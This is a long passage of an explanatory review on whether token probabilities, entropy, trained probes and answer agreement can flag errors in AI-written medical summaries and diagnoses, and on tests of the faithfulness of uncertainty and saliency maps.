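Here h is the token's list of numbers at a layer near the end of the model, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens, so later pieces of a name that look certain don't lower its score. A stronger version of the probe also makes small learned adjustments to the model.

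Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on answers to medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark they had not used in training. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.65 for Llama-3.3-70B. The linear probe scored 0.86 and 0.87, and the stronger version 0.90 and 0.91.

| Text and unit | Did the scoring model write it? | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of the best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
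| Doctors' discharge summaries, tokens (two medical models) | No | 0.43 and 0.48 | 0.88 and 0.89 |
| Chest X-ray reports, findings | Yes | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Long medical answers, entities (two Llama models) | Yes | 0.65 and 0.67 | 0.90 and 0.91 |

The rows define errors differently, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. But the trained detector beats entropy by a wide margin in every row. Entropy did better in the rows where the model had written the text than in the others, which fits the objection that Reverse Probing's setting was unfair to entropy. The units were also larger in those rows, and this alone could explain some of the difference.

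Which model wrote the text seems to matter less for trained detectors. Obeso and colleagues tested the stronger probes for each of five models on answers written by the other four. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. They conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that the models share. A hospital could therefore reasonably check a closed model's draft with a probe on an open model. The result is also further evidence that a trained detector measures something other than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

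Another AI model, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, labelled the long answers. A person checked the labels on 50 entities and agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers inserted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The labels cover facts about the world, so results based on them don't show whether a probe would detect a draft that contradicted the patient's chart.

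### How many flags would be right?

The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 tokens flags 80% of unsupported tokens (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of supported tokens unflagged (its specificity). When 2% of tokens are unsupported, about one in seven of its flags is correct. In a 300-token draft with 6 unsupported tokens, it would produce about 5 correct flags and 29 false ones.

The table compares this with other assumptions. For the last two rows, we assume that the sensitivities Obeso and colleagues measured for Llama-3.3-70B on medical answers also hold for tokens in a discharge summary.

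| Detector and text | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 4.8 | 29.4 | 14% |
| The same detector when 7.33% of tokens are unsupported, as in the doctors' summaries | 17.6 | 27.8 | 39% |
| 80% sensitivity, 98.4% specificity | 4.8 | 4.7 | 51% |
| Best trained probe: 71% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 4.3 | 29.4 | 13% |
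| Entropy: 24% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 1.4 | 29.4 | 5% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only 1.6% of supported tokens instead of 10%. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would barely help, since it would add only about one correct flag. Obeso and colleagues consider their own probes too unreliable for high-stakes use because they miss about 30% of invented entities even when they wrongly flag 10% of real ones.

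A doctor would probably see fewer than 34 separate marks, because neighbouring tokens often get similar scores and would merge into phrases. The six unsupported tokens might also form only one or two phrases, so one or two correct marks could cover them all. The share of correct marks could be higher or lower than one in seven, depending on how the false flags cluster.

Many drafts would contain no unsupported words. The experts marked 9 unsupported spans in the 20 annotated summaries that GPT-4 wrote without examples to follow, so at least 11 of those summaries had none. In a 300-token draft with no unsupported words, a detector with 90% specificity would still falsely flag about 30 tokens.

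### Errors with no single wrong word

A highlight also has to cover the right words, and even people who agree that a sentence is wrong may disagree about which words to mark. *Enoki* (2026) points out that annotators often mark a whole phrase when only a small part of it is wrong. In Obeso and colleagues' example, "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be incorrect. A detector that marked just those digits would help a reader more but would lose points in a test that scored every token of the phrase.

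Other errors can't be traced to a few wrong words. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) is a set of medical errors for testing whether detectors can locate mistakes. Three language models marked the words they judged wrong in 40 naturally occurring errors, and their marks overlapped closely, with an F1 score of 0.87. But a human expert who checked 18 of the marked spans accepted only one fully and another in part. Most of the errors reversed a source's conclusion. For example, a model wrote that the design of the thigh part of an artificial knee determines its alignment and that the shin part has no significant effect. The source had concluded the opposite, so highlighting any single word of the claim would be arbitrary.

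*MedHal-Loc* uses 300 deliberately inserted errors, so the wrong words are known. Inserted errors are easier to score but may also be easier to locate, so a good result on them wouldn't show that highlighting can find the errors models make on their own.

A detector that can't place its marks precisely can still be useful, because software can use it to correct a draft before a clinician reads it. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tried this on the same kind of discharge summary. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each summary counted 29 unsupported or contradicted statements in Llama-3.1-8B's drafts. They counted 31 after the model revised its drafts without a detector, and 22 after it revised them with a detector that pointed out doubtful passages.

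Seethakantha and colleagues then trained the model to prefer revised summaries to the originals, which reduced the count to 15. Their detector was MedCat, a tool that recognizes medical terms. When Hegselmann and colleagues used MedCat to flag terms that appeared in a model's summary but not in the chart, only 3.4% of the flags were correct. Flags this inaccurate would make very poor highlights, but a similar use of the tool helped produce better training data.

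The training reduced unsupported statements from 21 to 7 but left contradictions at 8, so contradictions made up more than half of the remaining errors. Contradictions are more likely to be false than unsupported statements.

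## Do token probabilities show when a medical answer is wrong?

It is easier to tell whether a whole answer is wrong than to find the wrong word in a summary. Token probabilities identify wrong answers fairly well on multiple-choice exam questions. They are less reliable when the model writes a diagnosis in its own words, and in one study of hospital patients they were no better than guessing.

### One letter among fixed options

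*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models, all now dated, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 families. Each model had to reply in a fixed sentence format with the letter of its answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the letter.

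The ratings were of little use because they were usually between 80 and 100 whether the answer was right or wrong. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.70. The letter's probability had a higher AUROC for every model, from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest, to 0.87 for GPT-4o. More accurate models tended to have more informative probabilities.

The entropy over the possible letters worked about as well as the letter's own probability. A score that combined the probabilities of every token in the reply did worse. For Llama 3.1 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the letter's probability alone, presumably because the rest of the reply was mostly a template unrelated to the question.

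For GPT-4o, a warning based on the letter's probability could be useful. The model got about 277 of the 2,522 questions wrong. At the best cut-off, a warning would appear on about 712 answers, including 241 of the wrong ones. A doctor who checked only those answers would review 28% of the total and find 87% of the errors. About one in three of the answers checked would be wrong. The result would probably be slightly worse on new questions, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same questions they tested it on.

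The best cut-offs were very high. The lowest was 91%, and those for GPT-4, GPT-4o and both Gemma models rounded to 100%. GPT-4o's answers below its cut-off were right only 66% of the time. A letter with a probability of 0.97 would fall below that cut-off, but the recipe that Villavicencio and colleagues used would give it an uncertainty score of 0.03 and almost no colour. To make the warning visible, a designer would have to set the colour scale separately for each model, using its results on questions with known answers.

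Sampling is a poor substitute for token probabilities here. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* approximates GPT-4o's probabilities by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the model picks each choice. Ten samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.999, and the best cut-offs are in that range.

### Correcting the numbers without improving the ranking

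The probability of an answer letter can be far too high even when it ranks answers well. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Confidence exceeded accuracy in all four combinations of model and language, and the average calibration error was between 24 and 49 percentage points. Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of that error.

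Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options, and gives its chosen answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.91 and 0.81. The first answer still ranks above the second, so a display that coloured answers by rank would look the same. With four options per question, the ranking of answers across questions can change, though a single temperature never changes which option the model prefers.

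The ranking in Mariya's tests was weaker than GPT-4o's. The best AUROC was 0.73, for Qwen2.5-7B in English, using the margin between the top two options. That was still useful for selecting answers. Qwen got 44% of the English questions wrong, but only 10% of the fifth on which it was most confident.

The lowest AUROC was 0.58, for the model Jais on the Arabic questions. Bentegeac and colleagues found a similar result on exam questions from mainland China, where Phi-3-Mini's AUROC fell to 0.56. Mariya cautions that the English and Arabic questions differ in subject, level and number of answer options, so the gap may not be due to language.

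### The probability of "yes" and the probability of a disease

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, on data from 660 real hospital patients instead of exam questions. They turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked the models whether the patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or congestive heart failure. The models could answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and the researchers converted the raw scores of the two options into a probability. Expert physicians had established the true diagnoses by reviewing charts.

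The AUROC in this study measures how well the probabilities separate patients who have the disease from those who don't. It averaged 49.9 on a 100-point scale, no better than guessing. The probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have given every patient the same answer. Asking the models to state a percentage was hardly better, averaging 50.9.

Such a narrow range means the score barely changed with the patient's data. The wording of the question or the conversion of the scores may be partly responsible, so other ways of asking might work better. The data did reach the models' inner layers. When Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on the numbers from Mistral's last layer, it detected sepsis with an AUROC of 71. But the classifier learned from the patients' diagnoses, so its success doesn't show that Mistral itself could recognize sepsis.

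These results also show how a useless score can appear well calibrated. For sepsis, the token score had a calibration error of 0.07, lower than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same patient data. This is probably because 43% of the patients had sepsis, fairly close to the 33% chance that the models gave everyone. Only 16% had an abnormal rhythm and 11% had heart failure, and the calibration errors for those conditions were larger, between 0.18 and 0.25. A program that gave all 660 patients a 43% chance of sepsis would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish the patients who had it from those who didn't.

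Gao and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than poor performance. A language model learns how text tends to continue, whereas the probability of a disease depends on how common it is among similar patients and how strongly the findings point to it. Suppose a finding occurs in 60% of patients with heart failure and 20% of patients without it. If 11% of a hospital's patients have heart failure, the probability for a patient with this finding is:

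(0.60 × 0.11) ÷ (0.60 × 0.11 + 0.20 × 0.89) = 27%

In a hospital where 43% of patients have heart failure, the same calculation gives 69%. If the prompt describes only the patient, the model receives identical text in both hospitals and gives "yes" the same probability, which can't be right in both.

Language models sometimes do better than chance on yes-or-no judgements about people. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* used questionnaires to predict which students would screen positive for depression. GPT and Gemini models had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, slightly below the 0.83 to 0.85 of two conventional classifiers. The models could rank students by risk, but the results don't isolate the contribution of token probabilities.

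### Answers in the model's own words

A clinician's question usually has no list of options. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) approximated this setting with 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. Ten open models each wrote out an answer and put the letter of the chosen option in brackets. The token scores covered the whole written answer instead of the letter alone. The researchers compared these scores with a version of semantic entropy that grouped ten answers by chosen option.

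Ren and colleagues removed the answer options and asked for a diagnosis at six levels of information. They used 171 synthetic consultations from the DDXPlus dataset, 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD, and 181 exam cases. They compared ten token-based methods, thirteen based on agreement between repeated answers, and four in which the model judged its own answer.

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested a newer open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 551 simulated emergency cases based on hospital records. The model questioned a simulated patient, requested test results and submitted a diagnosis. The researchers ran each case five times, averaged the log probabilities of the diagnosis's tokens and measured how similar the five diagnoses were.

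The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers with the best token score and the best score based on repeated answers:

| Task and model | Token score | Repeated answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic consultations, Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.65 | Ren and colleagues |
| Doctor–patient dialogues, Llama 3.1 | 0.56 | 0.63 | Ren and colleagues |
| Exam cases without options, Llama 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | Ren and colleagues |
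| Written answers, DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.69 | 0.84 | Testoni and Calixto |
| Written answers, s1.1-32B | 0.77 | 0.86 | Testoni and Calixto |
| Simulated emergency cases, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.75 | 0.86 | Zhang and colleagues |

Agreement between repeated answers scored better in five of the six rows. Testoni and Calixto describe an earlier comparison on diagnosis and treatment questions in which agreement also did better, but they consider its models outdated. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement was the best signal for the diagnosis in three more models, Qwen-3.5, GLM-5 and GPT-OSS.

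The token scores in the first three rows somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best of ten methods and a different method scored highest in each row. Entropy did best on the exam cases, with an AUROC of 0.77, but scored 0.50 on the synthetic consultations. A hospital that chose entropy for its exam results could therefore get a display that was no better than guessing during consultations.

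Comparing repeated answers also has weaknesses. In Ren and colleagues' tests, agreement among GPT-4.1's answers had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, slightly below Llama 3.1's on all three datasets. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, GPT-4.1's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 on cardiology questions but 0.75 on gastroenterology. These figures are uncertain because the model got only about a tenth of the 145 questions in each specialty wrong.

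### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, researchers have to decide which tokens to score. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used the probability of the first word, "yes" or "no", as the model's confidence. It excluded DeepSeek-R1-7B from this analysis because that model's first token was part of its reasoning. Testoni and Calixto scored only the final answer, after finding that this gave more reliable estimates than including the reasoning.

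A model's reasoning can be better evidence of whether its answer is correct than its token probabilities are. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, questions, and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, then trained a simple regression on 40% of the medical questions to predict correctness from these counts. On the remaining medical questions, the regression's AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, well above the token score, and 0.77 for s1.1-32B, about the same as the token score. This method needs only one answer per medical question, unlike repeated sampling.

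Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for hedging words. Having fewer of them in GLM-4.5-Air's written reasoning predicted a correct diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the token probability of the diagnosis. Both this method and the earlier one require access to the model's reasoning, which isn't available for many commercial models.

### When the model lacks information

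A doctor would want a model's confidence to fall when important information is missing. Zhang and colleagues tested this by withholding the medical history from the simulated patient, who then made up symptoms. The model's accuracy fell from 91% to 70%. Agreement among its five diagnoses fell sharply, but the token probabilities changed much less. For pneumonia, they rose and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy declined.

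The token probabilities ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones about as well as before. But if a hospital had set a fixed threshold using complete records, many more wrong diagnoses could pass it when the records were incomplete.

Ren and colleagues tested a simulated doctor that kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold. When they measured confidence by average token probability, it stopped after an average of 5 utterances and got 24% of diagnoses right. When they used the model's stated confidence instead, it continued for 25 utterances and got 36% right. These results depend partly on the thresholds, but the average token probability was high before the model had enough information.

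Their own method, MedConf, reached 36% in 18 utterances. It retrieves medical texts about the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms, and checks which of them the patient has, lacks or hasn't mentioned. The model then turns this list into a confidence score. Across both models and all three datasets, its AUROC for detecting wrong diagnoses was between 0.67 and 0.80. It detected them better than token probabilities did, and it also lists missing symptoms, which a doctor could act on.

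Agreement was also better than token probability for deciding which cases could skip review. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, 272 of the 551 cases met a strict agreement threshold, and three of those had a wrong diagnosis. Only about 124 cases had a token probability of at least 0.98, also with about three errors. The drawback of agreement is that five runs use about five times as many tokens as one.

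Some answers counted as confident errors may have been correct. In one case, the model repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the colon, and the radiology report supported that diagnosis. The hospital had labeled the case diverticulitis because its coding system had no entry for epiploic appendagitis.

### The same model on two tasks

Decision models, a newer type of system, make it easier to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. They receive a case and a list of permitted answers, and return a probability for each answer without writing text. OpenAI offers this for GPT-6 Luna, so developers can get probabilities from a current OpenAI model, but only for answers they list in advance.

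Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave several such models 172 exam questions and 52 difficult diagnostic cases, mostly from published reports. On the exam questions, the model Jev was almost perfectly calibrated, and 98.5% of its answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were right. On the diagnostic cases, its average confidence was 66% but its accuracy was 50%. Of its 13 answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 11 were right, while GPT-6 Luna got 21 of 22 such answers right. These counts are small, but Jev's overall overconfidence shows that good calibration on exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on difficult cases.

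A list of options can also give false reassurance. The model has to divide its probability among the listed diagnoses, so one of them can get a high probability even if the right one isn't listed. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in 18 further cases, which the researchers left out of the main accuracy and calibration results.

Calibration also differs between models on the same task. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 licensing exam questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, between 1.7% and 12.8% were wrong, depending on the model. A well-calibrated model would get at most 10% of such answers wrong.

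The results differ largely because the probability measures something different in each task. On a multiple-choice exam question, the answer is a single letter token, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" don't compete because both would be under the same letter. In Gao and colleagues' test, the answer was also one token, but they used its probability to estimate a patient's risk. A written diagnosis has several tokens, many of which only complete a name, and the probability is spread over different wordings.

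The question format doesn't fully explain these results. Llama 3.1's token scores did well on exam cases without answer options, and Jev became overconfident even with fixed options. Exam cases are written to include the information needed to reach one correct answer. Real consultations often lack that information, and this difference may matter as much as the format.

### From a doubtful answer to a doubtful word

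If a model replies with only a letter, shading that letter is the same as putting a warning on the answer. Bentegeac and colleagues' results support doing this for models like GPT-4o, but not shading the words of an explanation that follows. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to written answers, where the decision isn't confined to one token.

An AUROC for whole answers measures how well a score ranks answers against each other, but highlighting depends on how words compare within the same answer. Suppose a model writes "Give metoprolol 50 mg daily" with probabilities of 0.50, 0.60, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, and only "50" is wrong. The average is 0.69, while another answer, with no errors, averages 0.90. The score correctly ranks the first answer as more doubtful, but "50" would have the palest highlight in it because its probability is the highest. A score could have a perfect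 AUROC even if the wrong word were the palest in every wrong answer in the test.

Errors are also rarer among words than among answers. If word-level marks had the same detection and false alarm rates as GPT-4o's warning, only 8% of the marks in Hegselmann and colleagues' model-written summaries would be correct, compared with about a third of the warnings on answers.

Calibrating the model by fitting a temperature to the answer letters on exam questions also doesn't turn its other token probabilities into chances of being right, because words like "however" and "daily" have no answer key.

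For a written diagnosis, the evidence supports at most one warning for the whole diagnosis, with a threshold that the hospital has tested on the same model and similar cases. To justify shading individual words, a developer would need texts in which experts had marked which words were wrong.

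## Is an uncertainty map an explanation?

A doctor who sees shading on "four" in the line about eye drops may want to know why the model wrote "four", why it was uncertain, or which words to check. A map of token probabilities doesn't explain the first two. It can help the doctor decide what to check, but only if someone has shown that the shaded words are wrong more often than the unshaded ones.

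### Why the model wrote a word, and why it was uncertain

Suppose two models each give "four" a probability of 0.40. One takes the number from the chart, where another line contradicts it. The other ignores the chart and follows the instructions most common in its training data. Their maps would be identical, so a reader could not tell which had happened. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on methods for explaining neural networks, calls this problem underspecification, meaning that several explanations fit the same inputs and outputs equally well. To tell the two models apart, someone would have to change the chart and see whether the probability changed.

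Displaying the alternatives would help a little. The doctor could see, for example, that "three" had a probability of 0.25. She still wouldn't know why the probability was split among them, because gaps in the chart and gaps in the training data could produce the same list. Similarly, a layer map can show the layer at which entropy fell, but not which information made it fall.

Clinicians can decide which words to check without knowing the model's reasons. A hospital can test the shading by counting errors among shaded and unshaded words. By that standard, the probability of GPT-4o's answer letter was useful for finding errors on exam questions, but entropy didn't help find them in the doctors' discharge summaries.

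### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the person reading it. An explanation can have either quality without the other. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of faithfulness as a discrepancy between an explanation and the model's real behaviour, which can arise when the explanation method approximates a complex model.

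A model's written account of its reasoning may be plausible but unfaithful. For example, the model might write that it put "four" because of the chart, even though it would have written "four" without the chart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that such accounts are often unfaithful, because many plausible stories can fit the same behaviour. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues call the false impression of insight that readers get from after-the-fact explanations "ersatz understanding".

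A token probability map can show the model's probabilities exactly and still be a poor guide to its reliability. If the display gives 0.40 for "four", the model did compute that number, but it would be a mistake to label the word "probably wrong". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this kind of error as a mismatch between the quantity researchers measure and the claim they make about it.

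Readers may also supply a plausible reason that the map doesn't contain. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations can help people assess a model in general but not in an individual case. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often can't judge whether an explanation of one case is sensible, so they rely on unwarranted intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images. If a method highlights a kidney in a scan, the doctor can't know whether the model recognized a kidney or responded to something else in that area. But a glucose value in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether the model's reliance on it was sensible.

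That reply only partly applies to uncertainty highlights. The shading on "ischemic" is ambiguous, even though the word itself is clear. The doctor might assume that the shading reflects a possible inflammatory cause when the model's only alternative was "vascular".

### What happened to saliency maps

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a model's prediction, raise a similar problem. Researchers often let visual appeal guide the design of these maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the model had learned. The researchers replaced the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the maps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the images, so a map that stays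 the same can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

Simple gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would alter the prediction, changed substantially when parts of the network were randomized. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the prediction back to the pixels, did not change no matter how much of the network was randomized.

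Two other methods produced maps that still looked right after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. A bird's outline remained visible, although the randomization had scrambled which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it. The researchers also found that an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced images much like some saliency maps.

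In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorized the labels but could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. They draw an analogy to CT scans, arguing that if an explanation stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

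Later studies showed that the scrambled-weights test has limits. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the test's result depended on the task, and guided backpropagation passed a modified version. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that random noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps have little in common. When they blurred parts of images and measured the effect on predictions, guided backpropagation did better than several gradient methods that had beaten it on the scrambled-weights test.

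Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map should not change completely when only the later layers have random weights. If the early layers ignore the surface of a lake, for example, that surface remains irrelevant. They therefore warn against using this test to rank methods or as the only reason to reject one, but they accept that a good map should depend on the model's weights.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats the test as necessary but not sufficient. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a brain imaging study, also uses it as a minimum requirement, and cautions that its checks don't show that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, one method failed the test. Randomizing the network's last block changed the predicted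 class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. The study calls passing such a test "a weak guarantee". The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports a medical imaging benchmark in which saliency maps were less reliable than people had assumed.

Similar problems occur with language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier used the internal numbers of a language model with random weights to predict whether a review was positive, and it did better than guessing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) evaluated automatic descriptions of features inside language models. The randomized models' scores were broadly closer to the trained model's than to a control's. A detector that reads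 a language model's internal numbers might therefore work partly because those numbers preserve information about the words, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Four tests for an uncertainty map

**Shaded words should be wrong more often than unshaded ones.** Suppose pharmacists check 500 shaded and 500 unshaded doses in AI-written drafts, and find 40 errors among the shaded and 10 among the unshaded. A shaded dose is then four times as likely to be wrong. The comparison should be between doses because doses are probably wrong more often than words like "the", so a program that shaded every number could beat guessing without using any probabilities.

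A word's shading should darken when the line that supports it is deleted from the record. Suppose the chart says to use the eye drops four times a day, and the model gives "four" in its draft a probability of 0.95. A tester deletes that line and has the model score the same draft again. If the probability falls to 0.40, "four" becomes darker. If it stays at 0.95, the number may come from patterns the model learned in training, and a doctor who took the pale shading to mean that the chart supports "four" would be misled. Deleting an unrelated line, such as one about diet, should have little effect.

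The chart may also repeat the instruction elsewhere. Deleting one copy might then change nothing even if the model relied on the instruction, so the tester would need to delete every copy. Reverse Probing removes the whole chart, so it can't show which line mattered. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues ran a rougher version of this test with missing medical histories, and token probabilities did poorly on it.

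**A harmless rewording of the chart should leave the shading in the draft about the same.** For example, changing "four times a day" to "four times daily" in the chart should have little effect on the shading of "four" in the draft. Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability and uncertainty*, describe a similar test on heart tracings. They added noise and measured how consistently a saliency method highlighted the same places. With noise that imitated a patient's movement, consistency averaged 0.85 when the model's classification was correct and 0.46 when it was wrong. With simple random noise, the averages were 0.98 and 0.87.

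Stability may therefore be some evidence of reliability, but Salvi and colleagues warn that a model can consistently focus on the right feature and still misinterpret it. A word-level map could likewise show low uncertainty for a wrong dose under every rewording.

**Shading should change when the model's weights are scrambled.** A map of plain surprise would pass this test easily, but passing would confirm only that the colours depend on the model. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, about 0.00001 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so the whole draft would be dark.

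The test is more informative for maps that combine token probabilities with other information. In Duan and colleagues' example, the relevance weights for "density of an object" were 0.75, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.13. The random model would give every token a surprisal of about 11.5, so multiplying by the weights would give scores of about 8.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.5. The map would look sensible, with "density" as the darkest word, but only because of the separate model that supplies the weights.

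A developer could also train an error detector on the internal numbers of a randomized model. If it found unsupported words almost as well as a detector trained on the original model, it would probably be learning from the words or the writing style. Such a detector could still be useful to a doctor, but its score should not be labeled "model uncertainty".

Useless maps can pass some of these tests:

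| Map | Shaded words wrong more often | Changes without the supporting line | Survives rewording | Changes with scrambled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades every number | Yes, compared with all other words | No | Yes | No |
| Shades random words, chosen anew each time | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The comparison of error rates is the essential test of whether the shading can help clinicians decide where to look. The other tests help establish whether the shading depends on the evidence, the phrasing or the model.

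### Dividing uncertainty among patient features

Salvi and colleagues argue for combining uncertainty with explanation, because an explanation without a measure of uncertainty can look more precise than it is. Fan makes a similar case and proposes that clinicians be able to trace uncertainty to causes such as poor data. For generated text, Fan suggests linking uncertain phrases to sources clinicians can check and letting clinicians view alternative responses.

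Explanations may be least reliable where clinicians most need them. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) report in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanations become unstable and unfaithful where a model's epistemic uncertainty is high.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, developed a method called egRUE that divides uncertainty among a patient's features, such as age and smoking. The model compresses the patient's data into a smaller set of numbers, then uses these to make a prediction. A second component tries to reconstruct the original data from the same numbers. A poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The method weights each feature's reconstruction error by its importance to the prediction:

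uncertainty = Σ |actual value − reconstructed value| × importance, summed over all features

The importances add up to 1. The total uncertainty is a sum with one term for each feature, and that term is the feature's contribution. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with a total uncertainty of 0.916. Smoking contributed 0.48, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked.

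This comment is useful, but the oncologist supplied the reason. The score of 0.48 means the model reconstructed an important feature poorly. It doesn't show that a more detailed smoking history would have corrected the prediction. The method also can't assign uncertainty to a fact missing from the model's inputs, just as a word-level map can't highlight information the text leaves out.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on medical images and on patient records in table form, not on language models. On the two sets of patient records, it detected wrong predictions about as well as entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.814 for lung cancer and 0.812 for both methods for colorectal cancer. Its main benefit there was the breakdown of uncertainty by feature.

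Five medical experts also assessed nine predictions about blood cell images. They first saw the image, the prediction and an uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed with the prediction. They then saw which parts of the image contributed to the uncertainty, and said whether their confidence had changed. Before seeing this explanation, they agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions.

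The explanations tended to raise experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. When the model was wrong but had low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. Confidence in the wrong prediction rose in four of the 15 responses, and in all four the experts said the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. The study was very small and had no comparison group that looked at the images a second time without an explanation.

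### Stating which evidence is missing

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfiDx, a set of language models that generate text naming the diagnostic criterion a patient's notes don't meet. In one case, ConfiDx diagnosed acute liver failure but labelled the diagnosis uncertain because the notes didn't satisfy the criterion "no prior history of cirrhosis". The patient might instead have had existing cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened. A doctor could then look into the patient's history, a much clearer next step than shading on the word "acute" would offer.

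Zhou and colleagues trained four open models with 70 billion parameters on hospital notes, half of which had some of the evidence for the diagnosis masked. Experts checked that the masking did not change the diagnosis. Pairs of complete and masked notes would also be good for testing whether an uncertainty map responds to missing evidence.

Training raised the models' accuracy at recognizing uncertain cases from at most 0.06 to between 0.59 and 0.66. The trained models' accuracy at explaining the uncertainty was only 0.21 to 0.25, and lower still for diseases not in the training data. ConfiDx was therefore much better at noticing that evidence was missing than at naming the right evidence.

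In a test on 200 cases, experts working alone did better than ConfiDx alone at diagnosis and explanation. With ConfiDx's help, one group of experts improved by 10.7% at recognizing uncertainty and by 26.3% at explaining it, with little change in diagnostic accuracy. The experts made their diagnoses first, and ConfiDx received these as input. The test therefore didn't measure what happens when clinicians see the model's diagnosis before forming their own.

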